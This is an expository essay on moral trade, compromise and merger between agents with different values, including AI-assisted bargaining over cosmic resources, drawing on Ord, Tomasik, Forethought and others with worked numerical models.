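# Moral Trade and Merged Values: Whether Bargains Between AI-Assisted Agents Preserve or Blend Different Value Systems

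## Trade, compromise and merger between agents with different values

People who disagree about what is good can often do better by making a deal than by fighting or acting alone. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, named one kind of deal. Each party to a moral trade accepts the exchange because it thinks the exchange makes the world better, or better meets its obligations, by its own moral view. In a merger, the parties hand their resources to one successor, or rewrite themselves, so that a single agreed goal governs everything they had. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that AI systems might prefer merging to trading. Both kinds of deal can leave everyone better off, but they differ in what happens to the parties' original values.

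Suppose two groups must share a hundred empty star systems. One group believes that only happiness ultimately matters, while the other cares mainly about wisdom. Each has a capable AI adviser that looks for deals on its behalf. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking everything. The two ideals come from *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle very advanced AI. The numbers are illustrative.

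The advisers might suggest that the groups take fifty systems each and build whatever they like. Or they might suggest one kind of society for all hundred, with members who are both very happy and very wise. If each group thinks such a system is 70 per cent as good as one of its own design, each gets the equivalent of seventy systems instead of fifty. Forethought calls this a hybrid good, meaning one use of resources that scores well on two value systems at once. Finally, they might suggest handing all hundred systems to a new AI with a compromise goal that gives some credit for happiness and some for wisdom. Neither group would decide anything after that, and the AI would build whatever scores highest on that goal.

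### The basic terms

A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents what an agent wants, including how it weighs risks. Suppose the happiness group gives a score of 100 to getting all hundred systems and 0 to getting none. If it is indifferent between fifty systems for certain and a coin toss for all or nothing, then fifty systems score 50. Not everyone's values can be represented this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists goods that resist comparison among the major challenges to the theory, and *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) notes that classical value pluralists reject any single scale. A calculation that starts by giving each outcome one number misrepresents the values of a person who cannot rank friendship against justice.

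The disagreement point is what each party gets without a deal. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes a winner-takes-all race between deep ecologists, who want wild ecosystems left as they are, and animal welfarists, who would remove most wild habitat to end the suffering in it. With even odds, each side expects 50 out of a possible 100, so the disagreement point is (50, 50).

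A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off by its own standards and none worse off. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no such change is left. Tomasik's welfarists offer a Pareto improvement in which they remove 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't need. They also keep some of every species and supply robots and simulations for spectacle. Tomasik guesses that each side would get a certain value of about 60 from this deal, compared with an expected value of 50 from the race. If the ecologists had an 80 per cent chance of winning, their disagreement point would be 80, and they would have no reason to accept an offer worth 60.

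In a merger, the agreed goal is usually a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, where each party's weight sets how much its utility counts. In the example of the hundred star systems, if the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, the successor scores a happy and wise system at 0.7 and a system for happiness alone at 0.5, so it builds the shared kind everywhere. If the weights are 0.8 for happiness and 0.2 for wisdom, a system for happiness alone scores 0.8, so the successor builds only that kind. The wisdom group would then get nothing, and it would refuse to sign because it can expect a utility of 50 from a fight.

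A weight is therefore different from a share of the resources. Tomasik imagines a paperclip maximiser with twice the power of a staple maximiser, adds up their values as (2, 1), and interprets the sum as giving two-thirds of the resources to paperclips and one-third to staples. That is a reasonable division, but a single system that maximised the total number of paperclips and staples, counting each paperclip twice, would make no staples at all if both took the same resources to make.

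How much agents can gain from a deal depends heavily on the shape of their utility functions. Values are linear when each extra unit of resources adds as much value as the last. Someone with linear values might think two happy galaxies are exactly twice as good as one. Values are saturating when extra resources add less and less, so a small share of the resources achieves most of the goal. Tomasik gives the example of an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself, perhaps with a few backups, and has little use for the rest of the universe.

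A party with saturating values and a party with linear values can both gain a great deal from a bargain. Forethought imagines a majority with common-sense ideals who turn the Milky Way into their utopia, while a utilitarian minority takes every other reachable galaxy. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* puts the number of those galaxies at 20 billion. The majority would already have most of what it could want, and the minority would have given up only one galaxy in 20 billion.

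Two linear parties have less to offer each other. If they want the same resources and have no hybrid good, each values a guaranteed fifty systems the same as an even chance of a hundred, so a compromise saves them only the resources they would have used up in a fight. They can still trade when they want different kinds of resources. Tomasik's paperclip makers, for example, want planets with iron, while a rival that runs simulations of happy minds wants stars for energy. Forethought still thinks large gains from trade between linear views are unlikely, because each view probably has a very specific best use of resources. Similar views don't necessarily lead to better trades either. Two believers who value the worship of different gods may have less to exchange with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

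### What "blending values" can mean

A compromise in outcomes changes what happens in the world but not what the parties want. Tomasik has serious reservations about space colonisation, but would let others pursue it in return for safeguards against future suffering. He stresses that such a bargain doesn't require sympathy for the other side's aims. Ord uses the political philosopher John Rawls's term *modus vivendi* for this kind of agreement, in which the parties act together for different reasons.

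When agents merge, a successor acts in their place and pursues a compromise goal, but neither side has to be persuaded to change its values. The happiness group could hand its systems over to the successor and still believe that wisdom has no value in itself. If both groups instead rewrote themselves to pursue the compromise goal, they would lose their old values all at once, by agreement.

Convergence occurs when the parties' values, and not only their actions, become more alike. It can happen without a contract. The Mormon Church defended polygamy as a religious practice until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it under heavy pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, and Forethought cites the case as one where outward conformity eventually changed belief.

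Compromise can also make values converge. Ord draws on Aristotle's idea of habituation, that people become just by doing just acts. Someone who gives up meat as part of a bargain, for example, may come to care about animals. Tomasik observes that people who adopt a compromise for practical reasons sometimes begin to think of it as right in itself. So a deal that initially seems safe for both value systems may still change them over a generation.

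People can come to agree, or change their values, without their values converging. Two people who disagree about euthanasia may differ only over its likely effects, and if an AI adviser settles those facts, they will agree on the law while their values stay the same. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), brief conversations with each of three commercial language models shifted people's reported priorities towards openness to change and self-enhancement, and away from conservation and concern beyond the self. Yet their value directions did not detectably converge, since people can all shift the same way and remain as far apart as before. The shift had faded by the next task, whereas *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports one that lasted.

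### Three senses of diversity

People who want to preserve diversity may mean the variety of values that people and AI systems hold, the variety of outcomes in the world, or the number of independent decision-makers. A deal can protect one of these while destroying another.

| Arrangement | Values held | Outcomes in the world | Independent decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the resources | Stay different | Stay different | Remain |
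| Build one hybrid society everywhere | Stay different, at least at first | One kind only | Remain, within the terms of the deal |
| Hand everything to one successor | Founders may keep theirs, with no resources behind them | Varied or uniform, depending on the goal | One |
| Each agent rewrites itself to share one goal | One set | Varied or uniform, depending on the goal | Many bodies, one purpose |
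| Converge without any deal | Grow alike | Probably grow alike | Remain |

Variety of outcomes is the easiest kind to see and perhaps the easiest to lose by accident. *No Easy Eutopia* lists a future of almost identical, perfected lives as a possible moral catastrophe, since variety itself may matter. Peaceful agreement does not prevent this. Tomasik describes two ways for factions to settle their differences before space colonisation begins. They can each take a region, or they can agree on one compromise package and spread it everywhere. The second plan ends the race for territory because nobody gains by grabbing more, but it also makes every region the same.

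The opposite loss is harder to notice. A single successor whose goal rewards variety might fill the hundred star systems with a hundred different societies, which would be more diversity than the two groups would have produced on their own. But if the goal contained a mistake, no other party would have the means to act differently. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* similarly distinguishes pluralism in outcomes from what it calls procedural pluralism, which concerns who has authority to frame the problem, choose the categories, combine the evidence, revise the result and hear appeals. A system can serve many tastes even if no one can challenge its single fixed set of categories and its single aggregation rule.

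### Why AI changes the terms

Many deals that would benefit both sides never happen because of transaction costs, the time and money spent finding a partner, haggling, drafting the terms and checking compliance. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents could do this work very cheaply. An AI agent is limited more by computing power than by time, so it can hold many negotiations at once and start them far in advance. It can also help people find out what they want, as when a house-hunting agent notices that its client keeps favouring homes near parks. This help may matter more for moral deals than for houses, since few people have ever worked out how much their ideals are worth to them.

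Trust is the other obstacle, and Ord considers it the main practical one for moral trade. Someone who gives to charity in return for a friend's vegetarianism cannot check what the friend eats. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make iron-clad contracts possible. A merger would require even less ongoing trust if the parties could check the successor's goal once, while building it.

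Some early evidence suggests that enforcement helps. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of AI agents played a board game in which players often needed each other's chips to cross the board. When agents could only promise to spend chips on each other's moves, they earned on average 0.77 of the highest possible joint score. When they could also negotiate a contract that a program enforced automatically, they earned 0.89. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 61 per cent of games without a contract and 79 per cent with an automatic one, but in only 46 per cent when the contract was in ordinary language and another AI model interpreted it during play. The agents seem to have relied too much on these ordinary-language contracts and stopped making the further trades they needed.

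Easier negotiation will not make every deal hold. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms whose automation harms other firms through the market for their products. Each firm still does best by automating, whatever the others do, so an agreement to hold back would fail even if negotiating it cost nothing. Shahidi and colleagues add that agents can crowd a market, as when employers receive too many machine-written job applications, and that an agent may misread the person it serves. They treat the net effect on welfare as an open question. Binding commitments can also enable extortion, because a party can commit to doing harm unless someone pays.

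AI may also reduce the gains from trade. Investors often trade because their expectations differ, and good advice would narrow those differences. More seriously, Forethought suggests that long reflection with AI help, together with enormous wealth, could lead more people towards linear values, once they have satisfied the wants that saturate quickly. The parties would then have less to gain from deals, even though deals would cost almost nothing to make. Differences over place, timing and risk would still leave some room for trade.

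### What the evidence can settle

Whether different values are worth preserving is a moral question, but researchers can partly study how bargains affect them. They can't learn very much from any single method.

Tomasik's model shows that, under its assumptions, risk-neutral rivals do better by making a deal than by fighting when each can give up first what it cares about least. It cannot show that real ecologists would accept robot animals in place of living ones, and the figure of 60 depends partly on that. Surveys are a good way to learn which exchanges people say they would accept and which they find offensive, but they are weaker evidence of what the same people would do after months of advice from an AI system, or with galaxies at stake.

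Historical data record what people did over generations, but the causes are hard to separate. Values in many countries have become more liberal and democratic. Forethought gives three possible explanations: a single wave of change that might easily have gone another way, the demands of industrial economies, and pressure to conform that comes from the desire for trade and the fear of war. Convergence would be a by-product of dealing with others only under the third explanation. If industrial conditions caused the trend, it may stop when human labour no longer has economic value.

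Experiments can separate causes, but in a much simpler setting than the real world. Because Wyse and colleagues varied the form of contract and kept the game the same, they can attribute the higher joint score to the contract. But they used six models, all behind the current leaders, and each played only against a copy of itself, for points that the rules assigned. When only one player could finish alone, the weaker player's average reward rose by 68 per cent under the automatic contract, while the stronger player gained nothing measurable. This helps show how such agents share a surplus, but the experiment did not test what two parties with rival ideals would agree to, or whether they would still hold those ideals afterwards.

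## Models of moral trade

Ord's main example of a moral trade involves two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to help people in poor countries. He usually eats meat because it is a bit more convenient, and he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Either can end the deal at any time, and once a year they ask each other how it is going.

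Both gain because each makes a fairly small sacrifice for something they value much more. Paul likes plenty of vegetarian dishes, so he doesn't mind the change much, and in return several hundred dollars a year go to the poor. Victoria cares about poverty too, but not enough to give 1 per cent of her income for that alone. Her donation also makes Paul a vegetarian, which roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Neither has changed the other's mind. Paul still thinks that animals don't matter, though Victoria would presumably be happier if he came to agree with her.

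People on opposite sides of an issue can still trade, as long as they agree about something else. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity opposing a bill in Congress, and her colleague Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a charity that supports the bill. The two gifts would roughly cancel out. Both of them like Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity, and would rather it get $2,000 than have $1,000 go to each side, so they give the money to Oxfam instead.

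The two donors needn't have planned to give the same amount. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could still redirect $1,000 each, leaving him $9,000 for gun control. They also needn't agree on how effective the campaigns are. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Rebecca then believes that $1,000 to each campaign is worth the same as $500 to hers alone, since her opponents' money undoes half the effect of her own. The trade would send that $2,000 to Oxfam instead, so she should accept if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her campaigners. Christopher can make the same calculation.

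A market could arrange such deals between strangers. Ord imagines donors registering the terms they would accept. For example, a donor might offer up to $6,000 to a campaign but agree to cancel a dollar of it for every 80 cents that donors to the opposing campaign cancel. A program would match compatible offers, much as a stock exchange does, and send any unmatched money to the campaign it was meant for. Both causes would keep their supporters but have less money to spend on opposing each other.

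Ord formally defines moral trade as any trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. Two charities that swap a car for a website redesign are not engaged in moral trade, even if their directors have different moral views, because the swap depends only on what each charity needs. Victoria would be making a moral trade if she paid a stranger to stop eating meat, even if the stranger only wanted the money. Two people who hold the same moral theory can also make a moral trade if the theory gives each of them special duties to their own family.

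### Deals when no single option suits both

Ord plots the options on a graph. Each option has two scores, one for how good it is on each party's moral view. One option is the disagreement point, and the parties can trade if another option is a Pareto improvement on it.

Sometimes no option passes this test at first. Suppose two people plan to spend Sunday afternoon on separate moral projects, and each scores this plan at 5. They would get much more done if they worked together. Working together on her project would score 9 for her but only 4 for him, and working on his would score 4 for her and 9 for him. Each would therefore refuse to join the other. (The case is Ord's, but the numbers are illustrative.)

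If they have many Sundays ahead, they can take turns and average 6.5 points each. If they have only one, they can toss a coin, which also gives each an expected score of 6.5. Or they can work on her project while she moves some of her charitable giving to a cause he prefers. If this lowers her score by 2 and raises his by 4, she ends up with 7 and he ends up with 8, so both do better than with the coin. Ord expects side payments to beat coin tosses in most cases like this one.

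The methods differ in how much diversity they preserve. Taking turns keeps both projects going. After a coin toss, only one project gets any work, even though both people had a fair chance. A side payment also concentrates the work on one project, but the other person receives some resources to promote their values elsewhere.

These methods also require more than a simple swap, which each party can accept just by ranking the outcomes. To decide whether to accept a coin toss, they need to know how much better one outcome is than another, and many moral theories are incompatible with that kind of measurement.

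### Which moral views can accept a trade

Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, and most of them don't care who brings a good outcome about, so they should see a lot of value in moral trade. But they may also be unreliable partners. If nobody can enforce a deal and nobody's reputation is at stake, most forms of consequentialism imply that a party should break the deal once breaking it would do more good.

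Deontologists believe that some acts are required or forbidden whatever their consequences. They can't agree to a trade that requires a forbidden act, but none of Ord's examples requires one. A vegetarian deontologist may think that not eating meat herself matters much more than getting others to stop. She would then offer less for Paul's vegetarianism than a consequentialist would, though she would probably offer something if she avoids meat because animals suffer. She may also be a trustworthy trading partner, because she thinks it is wrong to lie or break a promise.

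A more serious objection is that if Paul gives up meat only because he has made a deal, he isn't acting out of compassion, and on some views his act then has little or no moral worth. Ord replies that Victoria's act in persuading him may still have worth, and that it would be strange to see nothing better about a world in which fewer animals suffer. Societies also use the threat of prison to deter murder, and few people object that this gives anyone the wrong reason not to kill. This seems a good answer for anyone who cares at least partly about results, but it is less convincing for someone who cares mainly about good character, and here Ord relies on habituation. If he is right, a trade that virtue ethicists can endorse also tends to make the parties' values more alike.

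### The two trust problems

Victoria needs to know that Paul has really stopped eating meat. Ord calls this factual trust. Friends may take each other's word. Strangers could show each other their donation receipts every year and end the deal if one of them has stopped. This gives both a reason to continue, as long as they expect the deal to have enough years ahead of it. They could also put money in escrow with a third party, and anyone who cheated would lose it. If the deposit is large enough, even a small chance of discovery will deter cheating.

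Victoria also needs to know that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. This is counterfactual trust, and Ord considers it much harder to secure. If there is a one in three chance that Paul would have given up meat this year without the deal, the deal adds on average only two-thirds of a year of vegetarianism. Paul may not know himself what he would have done. Contract law can't help, and a long deal makes the problem worse, because people find it hard to say what they would have been doing ten years from now. Ord thinks the problem is smallest when the deal covers a short period, such as a year, and the parties are friends or people known to be honest.

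Ordinary shoppers seldom face this problem. In *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), Jeff Kaufman points out that nobody buying milk worries that the shop would otherwise have given it away. But he gives an example of a regular trade where the problem does arise, in which a neighbour offers, for a fee, not to build a second storey that would block your view of the sea. If the neighbour wants the extra storey less than you want the view, you would both gain from the deal. But you can't easily tell whether the neighbour really planned to build or made up the plan to get the money.

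The ironclad contracts that Forethought expects from superintelligent AI would mostly help with factual trust. A contract can force Paul to stop eating meat, but it can't establish what he would have eaten if nobody had offered him a deal.

A market in moral promises could also encourage the behaviour that people are paying to stop. Kaufman imagines people who eat meat only to sell a promise to give it up. Ord accepts that this could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but he doubts that it would make things worse overall, because people who expected their offers to do harm would stop making them. His reply works best when there is one large buyer. With thousands of buyers, each offer may do some good even though the market as a whole leads more people to start eating meat. One buyer who withdrew would barely change the overall effect.

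People outside the deal may also lose by their own moral standards. Someone who thinks that rich people should give their money to the arts has reason to regret Victoria's new donations. Ord thinks that such harms are unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all moral views take part, since many trades will also please outsiders. That condition matters because if a view's supporters are poor, they will have little to offer in exchange, and others can make deals that damage what those supporters value.

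### Dividing the universe

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill apply the same idea to the whole future. They doubt that most people will agree about what is best, even with superintelligent advice. They think it more likely that only a minority will reach the right view, perhaps as few as one person in a million, and they ask how much this minority could achieve by trading with everyone else. Their first example is a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He could get most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money.

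In their example, the common-sense majority wants the Milky Way, and the total utilitarians want as much happiness as possible anywhere. Without a deal, the majority would control 99 per cent of every galaxy, including our own, and the utilitarians 1 per cent. If the majority cares only about its share of the Milky Way, it scores 0.99. The utilitarians care about their share of everything, so they score 0.01. With the deal, the majority gets the whole Milky Way, and its score rises slightly to 1. The utilitarians get all but one of the 20 billion galaxies, so their score rises almost a hundredfold, to 0.99999999995.

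The majority could ask for much more than this, since the utilitarians have so much to gain, and the deal would still benefit both sides. But it depends on the majority having no strong feelings about what happens far away. In a reply in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes a person who would be content if their own region were as they wanted and the rest of the universe contained nothing they found morally repugnant. Many people with common-sense values might find the utilitarians' blissful beings repugnant, so the deal would not meet the second condition. Giving up distant galaxies would then be a real loss to them, and they might vote to ban such beings altogether.

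MacAskill makes a similar point in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He says that each side might get 99.99 per cent of what it wants from a deal of this kind, so society would not have to pick a winner among moral views. But he adds that people can't legally trade many things today, and that a future society might forbid the things a minority considers best.

Both value systems and both groups of decision-makers survive this deal. It also produces different outcomes, but in very unequal proportions. The view that began with 99 per cent of the resources shapes only one galaxy, while nearly all galaxies are utilitarian. The majority has no reason to object by its own standards, though someone who values a balanced mixture of societies for its own sake might object.

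### What people could still exchange

Moorhouse and MacAskill list four differences that could still make trade worthwhile in a technologically mature society.

Groups may want different natural resources. One may want rocky planets that people can live on, while another wants to protect especially beautiful regions of space. They may also care about location. A group attached to our solar system might give up distant galaxies to a group that doesn't mind where its resources are.

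Two groups may differ in how much they discount a benefit just because it comes later. Suppose one group mainly wants to help people who are alive now and values a unit of resources next century at half a unit today. It would gladly swap a claim on 15 units next century, worth 7.5 to it, for 10 units now. A group that didn't care about timing would be just as happy to give up 10 units now for 15 next century.

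Finally, groups may differ in their attitudes to risks that nobody can remove. Even a very advanced society might have to send a ship to a distant galaxy to find out whether aliens have settled it. A cautious group could trade a 50% chance of getting a hundred such galaxies for a guaranteed thirty. A group that was neutral about risk would value that chance at fifty galaxies and accept the trade.

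In each of these trades, resources go to the group that values them more, and each group then uses what it has in its own way. None of the trades requires the groups to compromise on what to build. The trades should therefore keep outcomes diverse, and may make them more diverse, because each group ends up with resources better suited to its plans.

### Why two linear views gain little

The trades above work less well when both sides have linear values and want the same resources. Suppose two such groups each control half of the universe, and neither values what the other would build. If each uses its half in its own way, each scores 0.5 out of a possible 1. No exchange of galaxies can raise one group's score without lowering the other's.

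A hybrid good can change this. If one kind of society scores 0.8 on both views and both groups build it everywhere, each group gets 0.8 instead of 0.5. A hybrid that scores 0.5 on both views gives each group only what it would have had on its own, and one that scores 0.4 leaves both worse off.

The hybrid can help both groups even if it scores below 0.5 on one view, because they can use it for only part of their resources. Suppose it scores 0.9 for the first group and 0.3 for the second. They could build it on 60 per cent of the resources and give the other 40 per cent to the second group. The first group would score 0.54, and the second would score 0.58, with 0.18 from the hybrid and 0.4 from its own projects. In this simple model, a hybrid can help whenever its two scores add up to more than 1.

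The test becomes harder to pass if the groups see some value in each other's projects. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill considers two utilitarians who disagree about what happiness is, and suggests that each might value the other's kind of happiness a tenth as much as their own. Each would then score 0.55 without any deal, so a hybrid used everywhere would have to score above 0.55 on both views.

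MacAskill guesses that hybrids this good are usually not available. He thinks the best things on a utilitarian view are probably far better than things close to them, so a small change to suit somebody else could lose most of the value. Forethought gives a reason to expect many such disagreements. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best, or which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. They would support nearly all the same policies with today's technology, but they would build different things if they could design minds from scratch.

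This is still speculation about goods that nobody has invented. If one group wanted as much happiness as possible per unit of energy and another wanted as much wisdom as possible, they might find that their goals compete. The society that is both happy and wise may sound achievable because people today can easily imagine having more of both.

People with linear views can also gain from trades that remove side effects. If one group's project causes suffering only because avoiding it would cost slightly more, another group that cares about suffering could pay for a different design. MacAskill thinks people who care about animals could end factory farming this way if agreements were much easier to make, since meat eaters don't want the suffering itself. He doubts that such cases will be common on a cosmic scale. The two utilitarians, for example, each think the other is wasting resources, but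 neither is harming the other.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's believers in different gods also have no hybrid that would satisfy both, because they agree that nobody can worship both gods at once. Either believer might agree with the environmentalist to build a temple in a protected forest. If this is right, values don't always become easier to reconcile as they grow more alike. Two groups may come to want the same resources for almost the same purpose, and so have less to offer each other than when they wanted different things.

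When trade adds little, a view's starting share of resources largely decides how much it achieves. Forethought roughly guesses that if 1 in 1,000 people have altruistic preferences, they will make up about 1 in 100 of those whose preferences are close to linear. If only one linear view were correct, and all those altruists held it, they would begin with about 1 per cent of the resources held by people with linear preferences and might not gain much more. Views that need little are the easiest to help, so Forethought recommends giving at least a small fraction of all resources to views that a small fraction can almost fully satisfy.

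Will MacAskill thinks that partial agreement combined with trade is the most likely way to get close to an ideal future, but he puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at only 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. He names threats and concentrated power among the obstacles. A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked why anyone should aim at such a narrow target if trade will probably miss it too, and suggested improving institutions so that society keeps improving. The two aims largely overlap, because institutions that enforce fair bargains would help with both.

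The deals that most benefit two linear views also make the world more uniform, because they fill the universe with one hybrid kind of society.

### Moral public goods

Even a perfect hybrid can only double the scores of two linear groups with equal shares. A hundred groups could gain a hundredfold only if one kind of society were almost ideal on all hundred of their views. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, describes a kind of moral trade that relies on goods everyone values a little and can work with very large numbers of people.

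Suppose 1,000 people have one unit of resources each. Each values a unit spent on themselves at 1 and a unit spent on a shared moral good at 0.01. They don't care what the others spend on themselves. Someone who gives their unit to the shared good loses 1 and gains 0.01, so nobody gives, and everyone scores 1. If all 1,000 give, each person scores 1,000 × 0.01 = 10.

The shared good is a moral public good, something many people want for moral reasons, no matter who pays for it. Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that he was distressed by poverty and would benefit from its relief whether he or somebody else paid. Paul Christiano later used the term in *Moral public goods*, where he imagined a kingdom with a thousand rich nobles and a million peasants. The nobles care enough about the peasants to prefer that every noble gives, but no noble gains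 by giving alone.

Christiano thinks this is a strong argument for redistributive taxes, and that it also applies between countries. If people in rich countries cared equally about themselves, their country and the world, each country acting separately might send about 10 per cent of its redistribution abroad. Everyone might still prefer an agreement that every country send 50 per cent.

Some of his readers doubted that people value such goods in the way the model requires. One argued that donors who really wanted to end extreme poverty would try harder to act together, and that people give mainly to be seen as good, if only by themselves. Another asked why countries cooperate on pollution and arms control but not on aid, though that reader later admitted overlooking the World Bank and an international aid target of 0.7 per cent. These objections raise doubts about how many real causes the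 model describes, though they don't affect its arithmetic.

### Getting everyone to pay

The pact among the 1,000 people is hard to keep because everyone is tempted to break it. If 999 give and one does not, the one who keeps their unit gets 9.99 from the shared good and 1 from their own spending. That total of 10.99 is more than the 10 they would get by giving.

An assurance contract is meant to solve this by taking people's money only if enough others sign. If the contract requires all 1,000 signatures, one refusal makes it fail, so Forethought models one that needs 90 per cent. Once 900 people have signed, each signatory gains 9 from the shared good and pays 1, for a net gain of 8, while each person who didn't sign gains 9. A person therefore has a reason to sign only if their signature might be the one that brings the total to 900. When people weigh this chance correctly, each signs with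 a probability of about 89.5 per cent, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time.

The contract is more likely to go ahead when the gains are larger. If 100 million people each value a dollar spent on the shared good at 0.1 per cent of a dollar spent on themselves, it goes ahead 99 per cent of the time. At 0.001 per cent, it almost never does, even though each signatory would get $900 of value for $1.

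Better technology may not solve the problem. If people know in advance that someone will design a voluntary contract for those who care about the shared good to fund it, each has a reason to change their own mind so that they no longer care. The contract would then leave them out, and they would get others to pay for the good they used to want. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to pay. The designer could promise to include everyone who had ever cared, but people might commit to refusing before the promise was made.

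Forethought concludes that governments with the power to tax are currently the best way to pay for moral public goods. But a tax also takes money from people who see no value in the shared good, whereas both parties to Ord's trades, such as Victoria and Paul, accept the deal. Christiano admits that the most selfish people would lose a little, but he isn't very worried about it. People with unusual ideals might also lose, and that seems harder to dismiss.

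A second model shows why Forethought also wants power to be widely shared. In this model, people have $100 trillion in total and can spend it in three ways. The first is basic goods, where each extra dollar is worth less to them. The second is private projects, such as simulated copies of themselves, where they value every dollar at 0.025. The third is a shared good, where everyone values each dollar at 5 trillionths, whoever spends it.

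| Who controls the wealth | Basic goods | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When 10 billion people act together, each dollar a person agrees to contribute brings $10 billion to the shared good. That is worth 0.05 to the person, twice the value of a dollar spent on a private project, so people move all their money for private projects to the shared good. A single ruler has nobody to match the contribution, so the ruler spends nothing on the shared good.

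Forethought also considers evidential cooperation in large worlds, which requires no contract. People treat their own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere in a vast universe will choose, including agents they can never contact. Someone deciding whether to give a dollar to a shared good can then expect a huge number of others to make the same choice. This removes the advantage of free-riding and could even lead a single ruler to give. But this reasoning only applies to people who accept such evidence as a reason to act, and the three authors disagree about how large the effect would be.

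### Do these pacts favour what everyone shares?

In the simple model, the pact gives the same outcome as a merger for as long as it lasts. Before the pact, the 1,000 people fund 1,000 private projects. Afterwards they fund one shared good. Their values haven't changed, since each still prefers a unit for themselves to a unit for the shared good by a hundred to one, but nobody could tell this from what they build. A successor that weighted all 1,000 utility functions equally would also fund the shared good, because a unit of it would add 10 to the successor's total and a unit of private spending only 1. Unlike in a merger, the 1,000 people remain separate parties and could choose differently later, if the terms allow it.

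People sometimes gain more from a pact to fund their group's shared good than from one to fund a universal good. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist in a world of 10 billion people, a billion of whom share the same nation and outlook. The nationalist values a unit spent on themselves at 1, a unit spent on the nation at 0.01 and a unit spent on something that all humanity values at 0.0001. A pact with fellow nationalists multiplies the value of the national good by a billion, to 10 million. A pact with everyone multiplies the value of the universal good by 10 billion, but only to 1 million, so the nationalist joins the smaller pact. If the whole world consisted of ten such nations, it would end up with ten kinds of society, rather than a single kind or 10 billion private projects.

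The result also depends on which values people share. Forethought uses the term "consensium" for whatever best satisfies everyone's common values, and suggests that it might include civilisations full of adventure and beauty. If people all valued variety, a pact could produce more of it than they would separately. They might also share a wish to punish wrongdoers too harshly, in which case the pact would make the world worse than private spending would.

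Private variety survives better when people's values are more complex. If people value some private goods only up to a point, they will buy those first. In the second model, for example, each of the 10 billion people keeps $100 for basic goods. Spreading power widely can then reduce spending on the shared good if people can't coordinate, because satisfying one ruler's private wants takes much less money than satisfying those of billions of people.

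The pacts might also have no effect on spending. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, and Forethought notes that they rarely give a larger share when they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought. A pact also makes each dollar do more good, since each person's contribution brings in everyone else's. People who kept to a fixed share would join the pact and still spend the rest of their money on their own projects.

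## Models of bargaining power and threats

A deal can leave everyone better off and still give most of the gains to one side. How much a weaker value system keeps depends mainly on what each party could do if the talks failed.

Tomasik measures a party's power by its chance of winning if everyone kept fighting for total control. This chance also sets the party's disagreement point. He accepts that basing deals on power conflicts with the democratic idea that everyone deserves an equal say. A faction may care about every creature equally, but its strength determines how much the bargain reflects that concern. Tomasik calls this "might makes right" and considers it unavoidable.

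A party's bargaining power also depends on how much it is likely to grow. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small now but could become much larger, so it shouldn't trade away its claim for little. He compares it to a start-up with a takeover offer. Waiting is risky, as Groupon found after it turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010. By 2012, Groupon's stock market value was less than that.

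A weak party can also improve its position by having something to offer. In Tomasik's example, a staple maximiser has half the power of a rival paperclip maximiser and might expect a third of the resources. If it finds a staple design with room for paperclips inside, it has no reason of its own to use it, so it can offer to do so in return for more than a third.

Some agents would still rather gamble. Tomasik imagines one that values a happy brain by the square of its size. To this agent, half of all matter would be worth a quarter of the maximum, while an even chance of getting all of it would be worth half. He thinks such agents are rare. Two of them could avoid the damage of a fight by tossing a coin for the whole universe, but then only the winner's values would shape it.

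### Is a deal always better than a fight?

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Peace*, on Overcoming Bias, that every side can expect more from compromise than from all-out conflict. His colleague Bryan Caplan objected in an Econlib post (2009) that some people surely have a comparative advantage in conflict, and that it takes only one willing combatant to start a fight. Hanson replied that deals are sometimes impossible to enforce, and that a party may need to threaten conflict to get the best terms. But he maintained that for every conflict there is some deal that each party would prefer to fighting.

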